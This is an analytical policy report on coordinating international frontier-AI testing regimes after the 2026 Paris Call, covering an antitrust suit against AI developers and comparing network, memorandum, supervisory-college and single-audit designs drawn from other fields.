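On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an attempt to bring governments and developers into one arrangement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but not the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra governments.

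*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the US had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Anthropic and OpenAI did sign, so the Call includes two leading American developers but not the US government, which can restrict whom they share models with.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they name the international network as a body that could make results more comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository could be the most useful part, because if every signatory filed its results by model, risk and date, anyone could look for gaps in coverage.

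The promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support such testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way that fits existing arrangements. A company could keep that promise and still withhold a model from British testers until American testers had finished with it. The signatories will also explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

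Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement sets no timetable or penalties. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau says he has nothing against the text, but it will fail without regulators to follow it up. The repository is an early test of his prediction, because outsiders can see whether it exists.

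Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The US and China both belong to the G20, so a British proposal there would at least reach the two governments missing from Paris. Getting agreement on anything specific would be harder. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports the Call but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risk and minimum requirements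 for independent oversight. His term ends this month, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

The UN General Assembly set up two relevant bodies in August 2025. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) describes them as a scientific panel that assesses AI's risks and opportunities and an annual dialogue where governments can coordinate their policies. The panel has 40 researchers. Neither body tests models. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the panel with the international network so that more countries help decide what evaluators measure. This looks feasible because the panel would need only the published results.

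Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compares the opportunity with the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944, which replaced a patchwork of national rules. The organisation worked without the Soviet Union until 1970, an encouraging precedent that she doesn't mention. But it leaves certifying aircraft and enforcing the standards to national authorities, so a similar body for AI would still need competent national testers with access to models.

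### How antitrust law limits developers

Developers could coordinate much of this themselves, but US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions worth less.

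According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs also say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned competitive bidding among its members because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court struck down the ban and held that competitors couldn't defend it by arguing that competition itself was harmful. If the AI companies did agree to slow down, they might not be able to defend the agreement by citing safety.

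The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove an agreement. Showing that competitors acted alike isn't enough under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision. Four executives who praise the same idea in public may have agreed to something, or they may just hold the same opinion.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company welcomed consistent federal requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both could be right about different activities, since companies can share a test for biological weapons knowledge without restricting anyone's products, which they can't do if they agree not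 to release stronger models before a certain date.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement could cover the sharing of test methods, incident reports and ways to bypass safeguards.

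Guidance describes what the federal agencies will do, but, as the September lawsuit shows, it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses. Congress has reduced this risk before without granting an antitrust exemption. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a qualifying joint venture are liable only for actual damages, and courts must weigh the venture's benefits against its harm to competition. The act could plausibly cover the joint development of tests. It would be much less likely to protect an agreement to delay releases, so a government that wanted a delay should order it by law.

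If an outside evaluator tests models from two rivals and tells each when the other plans to release, a court could treat the evaluator as the go-between in an illegal agreement. The lists that testers sign for different companies should therefore stay separate until the models are public.

### Four designs and their records in other fields

The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi studied the same difficulty among US federal agencies in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They argue that when several agencies share a problem, coordinating them is often better than merging them, because it can keep each agency's expertise while reducing conflict and wasted effort. They describe four tools: consultation between agencies, signed agreements, joint rulemaking, and direction from the president.

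One of their main examples is a joint rule on cars. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the road-safety regulator combined greenhouse gas limits with fuel economy standards, and California agreed to accept compliance with the federal limits in place of its own. Carmakers could then build one fleet for the whole country. The arrangement with California broke down in 2019, when the Trump administration revoked the state's permission to set its own greenhouse gas limits for cars.

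Presidential direction has no international equivalent, since nobody can give orders to both CAISI and the EU's AI Office. Regimes in different countries therefore have to rely on tools that each participant accepts. The table compares four of these tools.

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | What participants share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing network | Each member, for itself | Each member | Methods, tools and some results |
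| Memorandum between agencies | Each agency, within the terms they agreed | Each agency | Whatever the memorandum lists |
| College of supervisors | The home supervisor chairs; the others usually keep their own powers | The supervisors, often through fees on banks | Confidential information about one company |
| Single audit programme | Regulators approve the auditors together; each decides how to act on a report | The audited company | One audit report |

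The international network follows the first design. Its first joint exercise exposed a scoring error, but when the US stayed out of the third, the other members had no way to make it take part.

Memoranda can settle disputes over who is responsible. In 2009 the US Interior Department and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission both claimed authority over wave and tidal power projects in federal waters, which left developers unsure where to apply. A short agreement gave each agency its own part of the process. But memoranda are easy to forget. In 2005 GAO counted 71 agreements between the federal agencies responsible for food safety, and found that the agencies tracked them poorly and didn't fully carry out some. An AI memorandum should have a named official, a public text and a yearly report on whether each side kept its promises.

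Banking supervisors use colleges because one bank can operate in dozens of countries. The supervisor in the bank's home country runs the college, invites its counterparts and shares information about the whole group. Some EU colleges also jointly decide how much capital a bank must hold. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, reported that colleges had improved the exchange of information, though confidentiality laws still restricted it.

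The worst failure of a supervisory college came earlier, with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company was in Luxembourg, one of its two main subsidiaries was in the Cayman Islands, and its operational headquarters was in London. Until 1987 the two main subsidiaries had different auditors. Supervisors from several countries formed a college for BCCI in the late 1980s, but none was responsible for the whole group. Their regular meetings didn't help enough, because each supervisor had information about only part of the group. Authorities closed the bank only in July 1991, after an audit commissioned by the Bank of England found enormous fraud.

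The same could easily happen with frontier AI. American testers may see a model's results on classified cyber benchmarks, the AI Office may see its Model Report, and an Illinois auditor may see the company's internal controls. Even if the three met every month, they would miss a problem with how the model behaved inside the company if none of them could see that behavior.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program serves regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US. A manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have jointly approved, and a single audit checks the company against the rules of each country where it sells. Each three-year cycle starts with a full audit, followed by a smaller one in each of the next two years. If the auditors find very serious problems, they must tell the regulators within five working days, before finishing the ordinary report.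 The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the audits in place of its routine inspections but still investigates specific suspicions.

The programme's main strength is that regulators share the audit without having to agree on how to respond to it. Its cost has been a problem for small manufacturers. Canada made the audits compulsory from 2019 and, after complaints, allowed shorter audits for small companies. The EU, one of the largest markets for medical devices, only observes the programme, so a company that sells there still needs a separate certificate.

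### Which designs would work for frontier AI

The positions of the US and China limit which bodies can coordinate the regimes. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government can block access to their models, and it has shown that it is willing to. China, where most of the other leading developers are based, takes part in few of these arrangements.

A memorandum on access should come first, since none of the other designs can get a tester access to a model that the White House wants to withhold. The US, the UK and preferably the EU would agree on a maximum American head start, what each side may do with a model and how quickly they must explain a refusal. The White House would have to sign for the US. A later president could still abandon the memorandum, but breaking a published promise would be more embarrassing than making an informal request to two companies. In return, Britain's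 institute, which has more money and technical staff than CAISI, could take over some of the work.

The single audit is the best design for checking companies' practices. It also depends less on relations between governments, because an American audit firm could do the work on the developer's premises and no foreign official would need access to the model. If Illinois, the federal government and a foreign regulator each required a $2 million audit, and 70% of the work were the same, three separate audits would cost $6 million. A single audit would cost $3.2 million, made up of $1.4 million for the common work and $600,000 for each regulator's additions. Illinois is the only one of the regimes in force or about to start that will require an audit, so there are no audits to combine yet. The states could still prepare by approving auditors jointly before 2028.

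A supervisory college for each large developer is attractive but premature. In banking, the home supervisor has legal power to see the whole company, but CAISI, the natural home supervisor for OpenAI or Anthropic, sees only what the companies agree to show it. If Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary in the Commerce Department could run real colleges. Until then, the AI Office and the three state agencies could meet about each company's incident reports, with CAISI and the British institute as guests. They would first need agreements that protect confidential reports from disclosure under each other's public records laws.

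The network should keep to methods, where its lack of power matters least. Its members could also agree who tests each new Chinese open-weight model and publish the results in the repository that the Paris Call promises. For models that Chinese companies keep to themselves, the UN dialogue could realistically aim only for common definitions of a serious incident and a contact point in each capital. China Daily, a state newspaper, has complained that a "global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", and inviting China to agree to these steps would test whether Beijing wants to take part.

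Some people would prefer a single centre. The Google fellow Granados Hernández fears that separate national standards will leave companies with a patchwork, and Finlay's aviation comparison also supports centralisation. A patchwork does waste evaluators' time. Others think several independent centres are safer, because a single one can be wrong, run short of money or come under political pressure. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) argues that a well-designed central body could bring benefits, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation.

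The events of 2026 suggest that testing should be spread across several centres. If all the regimes had relied on one American institute, a change of policy in Washington could have ended government testing everywhere, and the British would have had no staff to resume it. Five institutes can also judge better than one whether a model is dangerous. The case for a single centre is much stronger for the paperwork around the tests, because companies gain nothing from submitting the same incident report in five formats.
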